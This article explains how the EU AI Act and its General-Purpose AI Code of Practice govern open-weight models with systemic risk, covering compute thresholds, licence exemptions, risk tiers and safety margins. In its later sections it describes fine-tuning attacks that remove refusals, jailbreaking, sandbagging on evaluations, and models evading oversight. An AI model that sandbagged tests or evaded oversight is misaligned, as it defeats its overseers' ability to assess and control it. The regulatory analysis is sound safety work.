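# Open-weight release under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: how systemic risk is accepted and compliance is shown

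## The EU rules for general-purpose AI models and what open weights change

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every company that offers such a model in the EU must have a copyright policy, and most must also keep technical documentation. Companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. The European Commission supervises these companies through its AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document, describes in detail how a company can meet its duties.

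Some companies keep a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, and then have little control over how people use it. The Act puts the same risk duties on both, although companies that publish the file have far fewer ways to carry them out.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model is a large neural network. Its weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of training, adjusts the weights using trillions of fragments of text, and the weights come to store the model's knowledge and skills. Anyone with the weights, some freely available software and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, whatever uses the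 licence permits.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It changes the existing weights using far fewer examples than pre-training, so it usually costs a tiny fraction as much. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and a hospital might use it to adapt a model to medical notes. Because the procedure works the same way whatever the examples contain, it can also remove behaviour that the developer trained in.

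Some safeguards, the measures that lower the risk from a model's behaviour, are trained into the model. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests without outside help. This training changes the weights, so every copy includes it. Other safeguards run on the provider's servers when it hosts the model: filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of misuse across conversations, and account bans for people who misuse the service. Somebody who downloads the weights gets none of these server-side safeguards by default, and can try to fine-tune the refusals away in private. The provider can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but it can't recall weights that have been downloaded.

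Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act lists release and distribution strategies, and the possibility of removing safeguards, among the factors that may influence systemic risk.

### When a model counts as posing systemic risk

Chapter V sorts models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation they set out, so a provider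 that departs from them takes a risk.

Article 51 defines the narrower class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to it if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In practice, the training compute threshold matters most. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold, and it expects the capability level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time.

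Under the guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, the generation of non-public synthetic data, and the training of any existing weights they build on. They may leave out the compute that trained a parent model used for distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if it has inherited much of the ability of a parent far above it. The European Commission says in its answers to frequently asked questions that it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or to meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. Whether those duties apply to small but capable open-weight models therefore depends largely on the Commission's readiness to designate them.

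Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will. Companies allocate computing resources long in advance, so the Commission asks them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts. The AI Office should therefore learn of an open-weight model of this size well before anyone can download it.

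With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the class, because it considers that such a model still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. An open-weight provider therefore cannot avoid the extra duties by training its model to refuse harmful requests. Safeguards count later, when the provider has to show how it mitigates the risk.

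Under the guidelines, a provider places a model on the market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository for download in the Union, just as it would by opening a paid interface. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the site that hosts the file. This applies even if the company is based outside the EU, and even if the download is free, as long as the model is supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

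### The duties, and the exemption for open-source models

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, give information to companies that build the models into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 54 also requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union.

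For models with systemic risk, the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page adds four more duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level;
- to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
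- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The duty to mitigate covers risks that stem from a model's development, placing on the market and use. The wording does not limit "use" to customers of the provider's own service, and Article 55 has no exception for open weights. The cybersecurity duty fits open-weight release awkwardly. The Commission describes it as preventing unauthorised access, theft or leakage, which still matters before the provider publishes the weights, but theft of the weights is no longer a danger afterwards.

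Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts them from the duty to appoint a representative. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the last sentence of Article 53(2) as "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks."

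| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Representative in the Union (non-EU providers) | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
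| Article 55: evaluation, mitigation, incidents, cybersecurity | Outside its scope | Applies |

The guidelines justify the exemption by citing the benefits of open models for research and innovation, and the recital under which a model with public weights, architecture and usage information already offers a high level of transparency. That transparency is a reason to spare the provider some paperwork, but it does not bear on whether the model is dangerous, so the exemption has never covered the safety duties.

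### Open weights are not always open source

Many models that the press calls open source would fail the licence test. Under the Commission's interpretation, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and distribute the model without payment. It may require attribution and the distribution of modified versions on the same or comparable terms. A provider may verify users' identities before a download if the check serves safety and does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A licence fails if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, bans redistribution, requires a separate licence for particular commercial uses, or adds restrictions once a product passes a certain number of users.

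The Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence that several AI companies also use for their weights, appears to meet the criteria in the Commission's guidelines. It allows commercial use, changes and redistribution free of charge, mainly on condition that people keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models appears not to meet the criteria. Anyone who accepts its terms can download the weights, fine-tune them and pass them on, but a company with more than 700 million monthly active users at the time of the release needs a separate licence from Meta, and the guidelines rule out this kind of user threshold. The guidelines do not name licences, so both results are applications of the Commission's criteria and not decisions it has taken.

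The French consultancy inno3 counts LLaMA as "open washing", the publication of supposedly open models under restrictive clauses. It blames the Act's minimal definition of open source for allowing this. The Commission's list of disqualifying terms leaves much less room for it. But inno3 also objects that a model can qualify even if nobody outside the company can access its training data or reproduce the model, and this is still true.

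The exemption depends on price as well as licence terms. Under the guidelines, a model does not qualify if academic use is free but commercial use costs money, if users must buy support to get access, or if the model is available only on the provider's own site, where users pay or see paid advertisements. A provider can sell optional services alongside a free model without losing the exemption. The Commission treats it like a price if users must hand over personal data to get the model, unless the data are used only for the model's security.

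A licence can forbid some uses and still count as free and open-source. The Commission accepts safety-oriented terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and non-discriminatory. Such terms give the provider a legal claim against a person who breaks them, but they do not disable the weights on that person's computer.

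A provider of a model with systemic risk has the same duties to the AI Office whether it publishes the weights under the Apache licence, publishes them under a restrictive licence, or does not publish them.

### When somebody else changes the model

Open weights make a model easier to modify, but the Act does not spell out when a person who modifies a model becomes responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who changes the model) becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original training compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

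Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a given model it depends on the amount of data. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would use less than a millionth of the original compute.

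The general test and the compute threshold can give different results. Removing a model's refusals may greatly change its systemic risk while using almost no compute, yet under the threshold the person who does it is not a provider. The Commission defends the threshold by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it will change the risk. This seems to imply that the original provider is supposed to foresee smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, although the guidelines do not say so explicitly.

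### Dates, and the 2026 Digital Omnibus

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to investigate and fine providers began. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that the AI Office took up enforcement on that date. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

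The August 2027 deadline may also apply to some new releases. The Commission counts everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, whatever the versions are called. It acknowledges in its answers to frequently asked questions that a release happening now may therefore still fall under the transitional period. If a company published a model in early 2025 and releases a newly fine-tuned version in late 2026, it may have until August 2027 to comply, while a model from a fresh pre-training run has to comply from its first day on the market.

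In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes that, according to Cooley, entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus left the rules described here largely unchanged. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and none are marked in Articles 51 and 53, so the 10^25 threshold, the open-source exemption and its limit still apply. The main changes, listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), are later deadlines for many high-risk AI systems (a separate category based on a system's purpose), new prohibitions, and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office. Enforcement against model providers began on the original date.

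CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has exclusive oversight of AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, with some exceptions such as law enforcement. If a company publishes weights and also runs a chatbot on them, the AI Office will normally supervise both. If an unrelated firm builds a chatbot on the downloaded weights, national authorities will usually supervise the chatbot, while the AI Office remains responsible for the model.

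### The Code of Practice

The Act states its duties in broad terms, and Article 56 provides for codes of practice that fill in the detail. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with input from many interested parties, and it was published on 10 July 2025. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose AI models and correspond to Article 53. Its third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and corresponds to Article 55. Providers can sign the Code to help show that they comply, or they can demonstrate what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Mistral AI has signed and Meta has not, though both publish model weights. For a signatory that wants to release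 the weights of a frontier model, the Safety and Security chapter matters most, because under its Commitment 4 the provider may proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable.

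## How the Code decides whether a model's risk is acceptable

Article 55 obliges providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not state how much risk may remain when they release a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a procedure for deciding this. A signatory identifies its model's risks, analyses and estimates each one, and compares the results with criteria it has already written down. It may proceed if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it adds safeguards or holds the model back, then repeats the steps. The European Commission provides the official text on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

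The signatory must complete the full procedure at least once before it places a model on the market, and again if it has reason to think its case for releasing the model has weakened. In between, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has described in advance, for example after a certain amount of training compute.

### The Framework

Commitment 1 requires each signatory to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how it manages systemic risk across its models. For the acceptance decision, the Framework must contain:

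- the acceptance criteria, including the systemic risk tiers, and a justification for them;
- a high-level description of the safeguards and security measures that the signatory would need once a model reaches each tier;
- an estimate, for each risk that has tiers, of when the signatory expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- an account of whether outsiders, such as governments, have a say in the decision to proceed, and how.

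The signatory must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before release. The notification itself is due within two weeks, so a company new to these duties has about six weeks to write down its criteria once it knows that its model will cross the compute threshold. For a large model, this deadline will often fall months before the final safety tests.

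METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template for such a document, based mainly on the Code (METR, 2025). It has separate parts for the acceptance determination and the estimated timelines to higher tiers, with example language that companies can adapt. METR cautions that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

### Identifying the risks

Under Commitment 2, a signatory looks for systemic risks in two ways. It first makes its own list, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, harm to democratic processes and the concentration of power. A risk on this list counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market and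 can spread at scale. A harm that much weaker models can cause just as easily would probably not count.

The signatory must also analyse four specified risks, whatever its own search turns up:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model makes it significantly easier for malicious people to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident significantly worse.
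- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for example by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

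For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. The release plan already matters at this step because the Code counts it among the possible sources of systemic risk. A CBRN scenario for a hosted model might involve a customer who tries to get past the filters and risks losing their account. If the same model had open weights, the scenario would have to include someone who downloads it, fine-tunes it to stop refusing, and runs it on a private computer where the provider can't monitor its use.

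### Analysing and estimating them

Commitment 3 has five elements, which can overlap. The signatory gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as research literature, records of past incidents and the abilities of other models on the market. It tests the model, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. After release, it keeps monitoring the model for signs that the estimate was wrong.

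The tests may include question sets, attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In all of them, testers must use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full abilities. Their elicitation must at least match what the misusers in the risk scenario could manage, and the Code names fine-tuning as one technique. If those misusers can download the weights, testing only the version that refuses harmful requests would understate the risk. For risk assessment, the Code's definition of "model" also generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards.

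Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too. A signatory may go without them if it searches early and still cannot find qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It may also go without them if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment.

The Code lets a signatory express its final risk estimate as a word such as "moderate" or "critical", as a position in a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a percentage range and a sum of damage in euros. Two companies can therefore describe the same risk in ways that are not directly comparable. A verbal estimate also leaves a company considerable room for judgement when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

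### Measure 4.1: the tiers

A systemic risk tier is a level of risk on a scale that the provider designs. For biological weapons, a provider might set one tier where a model helps untrained people complete laboratory steps they would otherwise fail, and a higher tier where it gives trained biologists abilities they lack. Companies used such scales before the Code existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for frontier models, and notes that every policy in its original August 2024 study used capability thresholds.

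Measure 4.1 sets three conditions for the tiers. The first is that they must describe what the model can do. A signatory may add other measures, such as the model's propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or an estimate of the risk. Testers can examine capabilities before release, whereas harm shows up only later. The condition also implies that refusals alone should not keep an open-weight model out of a tier, because training a model to refuse does not delete the knowledge behind the refusal.

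The tiers must also be measurable, so that the signatory can tell whether a model has reached one. The Code does not require particular tests or a common scale.

Finally, the scale must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, so the signatory must add a new tier whenever a model reaches the top one. Otherwise, the signatory would have no further tier at which it had promised to do anything differently.

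Signatories must use tiers for the four specified risks, but they can use different criteria for any other systemic risk that tiers do not suit.

The signatory decides what follows when a model reaches a tier, so reaching one does not automatically make the model too dangerous to release. The signatory must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why this ensures that the risks are acceptable. The Code requires the overall judgement because four risks that each fall just within their limits could be unacceptable together, although it gives no formula for adding them up.

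### The safety margin

When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin, an allowance for the possibility that it is wrong. The margin has to take into account limitations, changes and uncertainties of three kinds:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if the tests did not bring out everything the model can do, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
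- the effectiveness of the safeguards, which people might find "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

A signatory might treat a model as having reached a tier when tests place it somewhat below that tier. The Code does not set the size of this margin and requires only that it be appropriate for the risk.

All three items seem to imply that open weights need a wider margin, although the Code does not state this either. Other people can improve published weights for years, using training methods and tools that did not exist during the tests. People who download the model also have unlimited time to bring out its abilities, unlike the testers. They can attack the safeguards directly, which is why Measure 5.1 separately requires safeguards robust enough to withstand fine-tuning attacks.

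### Measure 4.2: proceed, or mitigate and repeat

A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. A company could therefore have to halt work on a model it has not yet offered to anyone.

If a model's risks are unacceptable, or the signatory can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must take appropriate steps before going ahead. It must withhold the model, restrict its availability (for example through the licence), withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also put safety or security measures in place, and then repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination.

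The provider of a hosted model keeps all of these options after launch, but the provider of an open-weight model loses most of them once someone downloads the weights. The open-weight provider therefore has good reason to use them before open release, by keeping the model on its own servers for a time or giving the weights only to selected researchers. It also has to take the forward-looking part of the rule more seriously than a provider that can reverse its decision later.

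Because the way a model is released is a source of risk, a signatory could reasonably conclude that the same model is acceptable behind a monitored interface but unacceptable as a download.

### Measure 7.2: giving reasons

The signatory records its decision in the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also describe how the signatory decided to proceed and whether external parties, such as evaluators, influenced the decision.

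The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. An open-weight provider that relies on the robustness of its safeguards might have to list the discovery of an easy way to remove them. If one of these conditions occurs, the signatory must update the report. The report must also compare the model's risk when all safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have brought out its full abilities. This comparison lets the AI Office see how much of the case for release depends on safeguards that a user might remove.

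### Google's tiers as an example

Google, which has signed the Code, gives an example of tiers in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and concern significant harm. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, still described this arrangement in late September.

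Google ties two kinds of countermeasure to the levels. Security measures protect the weights from theft. They follow a scale by the research institute RAND, on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers. Google added level 2+ to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Deployment measures limit what people can do with the model once it is available, or what the model itself might do.

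| Google's level | What the model can do, or has done | Recommended security | Evidence needed on deployment measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Helps people with low to medium resources, creating a material risk of attacks with significant harm | No fixed level | Assessment of the remaining risk |
| CBRN, critical | Helps the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | The same, plus a safety case |
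| Cyber, critical | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | The same, plus a safety case |
| Harmful manipulation, critical (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Level 2+ | The same, plus a safety case |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | No fixed level | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk |
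| AI research acceleration, critical | Has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | Level 3 | Assessment of the remaining risk, plus a safety case |
| AI research automation, critical | Can fully replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Level 4 | The same, plus a safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The last three rows correspond most closely to what the Code calls loss of control.

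Google's teams choose deployment measures for each level from options such as safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification, rather than following a fixed set. They test how well the measures work and submit the results to an internal governance body, which must find the remaining risk acceptable before any external release. The Code requires only a high-level description of the safeguards for each tier, so an approach like this may well be enough.

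Google's critical levels also fit Measure 4.1 less closely in other ways. Most of them combine an ability with an amount of expected harm, which no test can measure directly. Google therefore uses "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds to flag when a model may soon reach a critical level. The level for research acceleration describes an outcome that has already happened more than an ability of the model. Cyber offence has only one level, so if a Google model reached it, the company would need to add a higher one for the scale to still have a tier that no model had reached.

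Google treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model is below every level. If a model has reached a misuse level, its risk is acceptable once deployment measures have reduced it "to an acceptable level" and the weights are adequately secured. This test is close to circular. Google lists what it considers, including how well the measures work, how widely it will deploy the model and what other public models can already do, but gives no figure for the risk that may remain.

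A model can meet the security condition without the recommended security level if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The condition on deployment measures still applies, though Google acknowledges that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. Measure 4.1 has no comparable exception. It requires the risks to be acceptable and does not mention benefits, so a signatory that relied on benefits would have to explain why they make a given level of risk acceptable.

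The Framework that Google gives the AI Office may differ from this published policy. Anthropic, another signatory, says the Frameworks under the Code build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy. This suggests that a company can publish one document and give the regulator a fuller one.

### Do providers choose their own level of acceptable risk?

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art", but not "acceptable". It describes acceptance criteria as the criteria in the Framework that signatories use to decide whether risk is acceptable. One objection is that this lets a company that has spent heavily on a model, and earns money or reputation by releasing it, decide how much danger the public should bear.

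Two signatories with equally capable models can treat the same risk differently and both claim to have followed Measure 4.1, as long as each has written a justification. For example, both models might help untrained people with some of the steps towards making a pathogen. If one company has set a risk tier at that level of help, it must add safeguards. If the other has set its first tier at help with the entire process, it can publish the weights without adding any.

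*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of Google's policy, raises a similar complaint. It welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard but concludes that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

A practical reason for leaving the acceptable level of risk open is that a legal limit would need estimates in a common unit, and the methods for producing them are immature. Google writes in its policy that the science is still developing and that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. If the Commission had set a maximum probability of a catastrophe, companies would have had to compare it with estimates that nobody trusted much.

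The Code's main answer to the objection is that a signatory must set its criteria in advance, justify them, and show them to the AI Office, so it cannot choose its limit freely or in secret. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary, predicts that the Code's concrete standards will make companies' practices safer. How well these duties answer the objection depends on how much each one binds a company that wants to release its model anyway.

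Setting criteria in advance makes it harder for a signatory to set the limit just above a model's test results. But a signatory can update its Framework at any time, as long as it records how and why in a changelog. The deadline of two weeks before release arguably covers an updated Framework too, though Measure 1.3 does not say so. Frequent revision is normal, and Google has published four versions of its policy since May 2024. Under the current version, if a model sets off an alert but Google judges it to be still far from the critical level, Google's response may include moving the alert threshold. This could be a sensible correction of a badly calibrated test or a way to avoid an inconvenient result, and an outsider would need the underlying evidence to tell which.

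The requirement that the Framework be state-of-the-art strengthens the duty to justify, because the Code defines the term as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice. The AI Office also receives the Frameworks of all signatories with models in this class. In the example of the two companies, it would have both documents and could ask the second why its first tier is so much higher, but it could not point to a rule that the tier breaks. If every company set its tiers too high, comparing Frameworks would not reveal the problem, and the AI Office would need independent research to argue that they were all wrong.

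Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted Framework, and any update to it, within five business days of confirming it. They must provide the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide without delay an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding. Under Measure 10.2, signatories must publish summaries of these documents only if and insofar as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

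These duties largely address the criticism that companies can make up their criteria afterwards without scrutiny. They do much less to limit how much risk is accepted, which the provider decides until the AI Office challenges it. The AI Office can do so because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. But the Code does not require providers to wait for the Office's approval before release, and the Office may see the reasons for proceeding only on the day the model comes out. An objection a few weeks later can still lead the company to add filters to a hosted model or suspend access to it, but it would come too late for copies of open weights that have already been downloaded.

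## What the Code asks of safeguards that fine-tuning can remove

A signatory may count a model's safeguards when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it plans to publish the weights, it has to judge how much those safeguards reduce the risk when anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. The Safety and Security chapter has no separate rules for open weights, so the provisions for all models with systemic risk apply. Together, these provisions mean that a safeguard counts for little if fine-tuning can easily undo it. This seems to limit how dangerous a model's abilities can be if its provider wants to publish it.

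### Where the chapter mentions downloadable weights

Samwald and colleagues mention model parameters (another word for weights) that the public can download in only three parts of the chapter:

- Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release, obliges signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the model, and lists publishing the weights as one way to do so. It also suggests that providers monitor what outsiders cannot see, such as the hidden reasoning of a model whose weights are not public.
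- Measure 5.1, on safeguards, gives staged access as an example. A provider might serve only vetted users to begin with, or hold back the weights at first.
- Commitment 6, on security, applies until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not apply at all to a model that is less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download.

None of these passages lowers the standard for an open-weight model's safeguards.

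Commitment 6 does affect the decision to publish. It requires enough security to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised release acceptable. If a provider concludes that a leak of its weights would create an unacceptable risk, it could hardly call the risk of publishing the same weights acceptable, because publication would give everyone what a thief would have had. To publish, it would need a safer version than the one it had been guarding. Whether refusal training makes a version safer in this sense depends on Measure 5.1.

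### Measure 5.1: how robust is robust enough?

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and requires the signatory to take into account how it releases and distributes the model. The measure names two kinds of pressure, fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking. A fine-tuning attack changes the weights, for example by training the model on harmful questions paired with full answers. Jailbreaking does not change the weights, but uses prompts worded to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give.

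Under the chapter's glossary, the word "including" introduces a minimum, so a safeguard must be sufficiently robust to be appropriate. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and under Commitment 5 the purpose of safeguards is to ensure that the risks are acceptable. "Sufficiently robust" therefore most naturally means robust enough to keep the risk acceptable when people attack the safeguards. Weak safeguards may be sufficient for a model that could do little harm without them.

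The Code does not state how strong an attack the safeguards must withstand. For theft, the glossary describes the outside thieves that every signatory must plan for as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. For fine-tuning, a provider has to derive a benchmark from its own risk scenarios, and the result will differ greatly depending on whether it imagines a student with one rented processor or a well-funded group with machine learning engineers.

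The clause on release strategy could make the test either harder or easier for open-weight models. On a strict reading, their safeguards must withstand more than a hosted model's, because people who hold the weights can attack them as often as they like without anyone noticing. A company that hosts its model and offers no fine-tuning service has little reason to worry about fine-tuning attacks unless somebody steals the weights. If it sells fine-tuning, it can screen customers' training data. On a lenient reading, the measure should require less of an open-weight provider because it has fewer tools.

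The chapter's recitals support the strict reading. One states that signatories should interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Another requires proportionality to the size of the risk, which does not shrink when a provider chooses to give up control over its model. The same recital separately allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies.

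Measure 5.1 lists examples of safeguards but does not sort them by whether they still work after someone downloads the model. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from how each safeguard works.

| Safeguard in Measure 5.1 | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Stays in effect unless somebody trains the model on the missing material |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Works only on services that choose to run it |
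| Training the model to refuse | Present in every copy, but exposed to fine-tuning |
| Staging access | Ends when the provider publishes the weights |
| Tools that help others reduce the risk | Can keep working, because they need not depend on the downloaded copy |
| Quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour | Useful only if the guarantee still holds after somebody changes the model |
| Identification and incident monitoring for AI agents | Depends on whether users and other companies take part |

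A provider can combine several of these safeguards. Before releasing the weights, it might filter the training data, keep the model on its own servers for three months, and give hospitals and software companies tools to defend themselves. The measure does not require any particular combination, but the safeguards the provider relies on must still work once people have downloaded the model.

### Which versions count as the model

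The glossary's definition of "model" includes widely used versions and, for risk assessment, versions with few or no safeguards. The word refers to a single version only when the chapter compares one model with another.

This definition affects open-weight models more than hosted ones. A company that trains its model to refuse some requests often also has a "helpful-only" version, which answers everything. If the company hosts the model, the helpful-only version stays on its servers, and the public could get it only through a leak. If the company publishes the weights of the refusing version, someone can fine-tune the refusals away and get something close to the helpful-only version, so the unsafeguarded version accounts for much more of the risk.

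The definition does not depend on who made a version, and the glossary defines "use" of a model as use by the signatory or by other actors. This weakens the argument that a provider isn't responsible for versions that strangers make. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who removes refusals with little compute normally does not become a provider, so if the original provider could ignore the resulting version, nobody would have to assess it.

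Appendix 1.3.3 supports the same reading by listing "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a potential source of systemic risk. It also lists release and distribution strategies, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious people who might misuse the model. Because these sources are only potential, the appendix does not imply that every open release is dangerous. But the safety margin must cover changes in the sources of risk, so a provider must allow for the possibility that guardrails may become easier to remove.

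### How testers must attack the model

Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to match what the misusers in the risk scenario could do. Testers of an open-weight model should therefore fine-tune it to stop it refusing and, if those misusers could manage it, train it further in the dangerous skill.

Testers must also reproduce the conditions in which people are likely to use the model, including the tools and software around it. If developers already connect similar models to laboratory software, for instance, the provider must test that combination unless it can exclude a similar use of its own model. An open-weight provider can rarely exclude such use, because it does not control what people connect to their copies. Testers must also reduce the chance of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs worse because it has detected a test.

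Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations to assess how well safeguards work, including under fine-tuning attacks. The tests must go deeper the more the decision to accept the risk depends on a particular safeguard. The signatory must consider how far its safeguards work as planned, how far people can get around them or already have, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. For open weights, the likelihood of change is the hardest of these to assess, because the assessment has to hold for as long as people keep copies of the weights.

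A provider can largely avoid this testing by not relying on the model's refusals, but it must instead show that the model's risk is acceptable without them. For a model well below the first dangerous tier, this may be easier than proving that refusals would survive every plausible attack.

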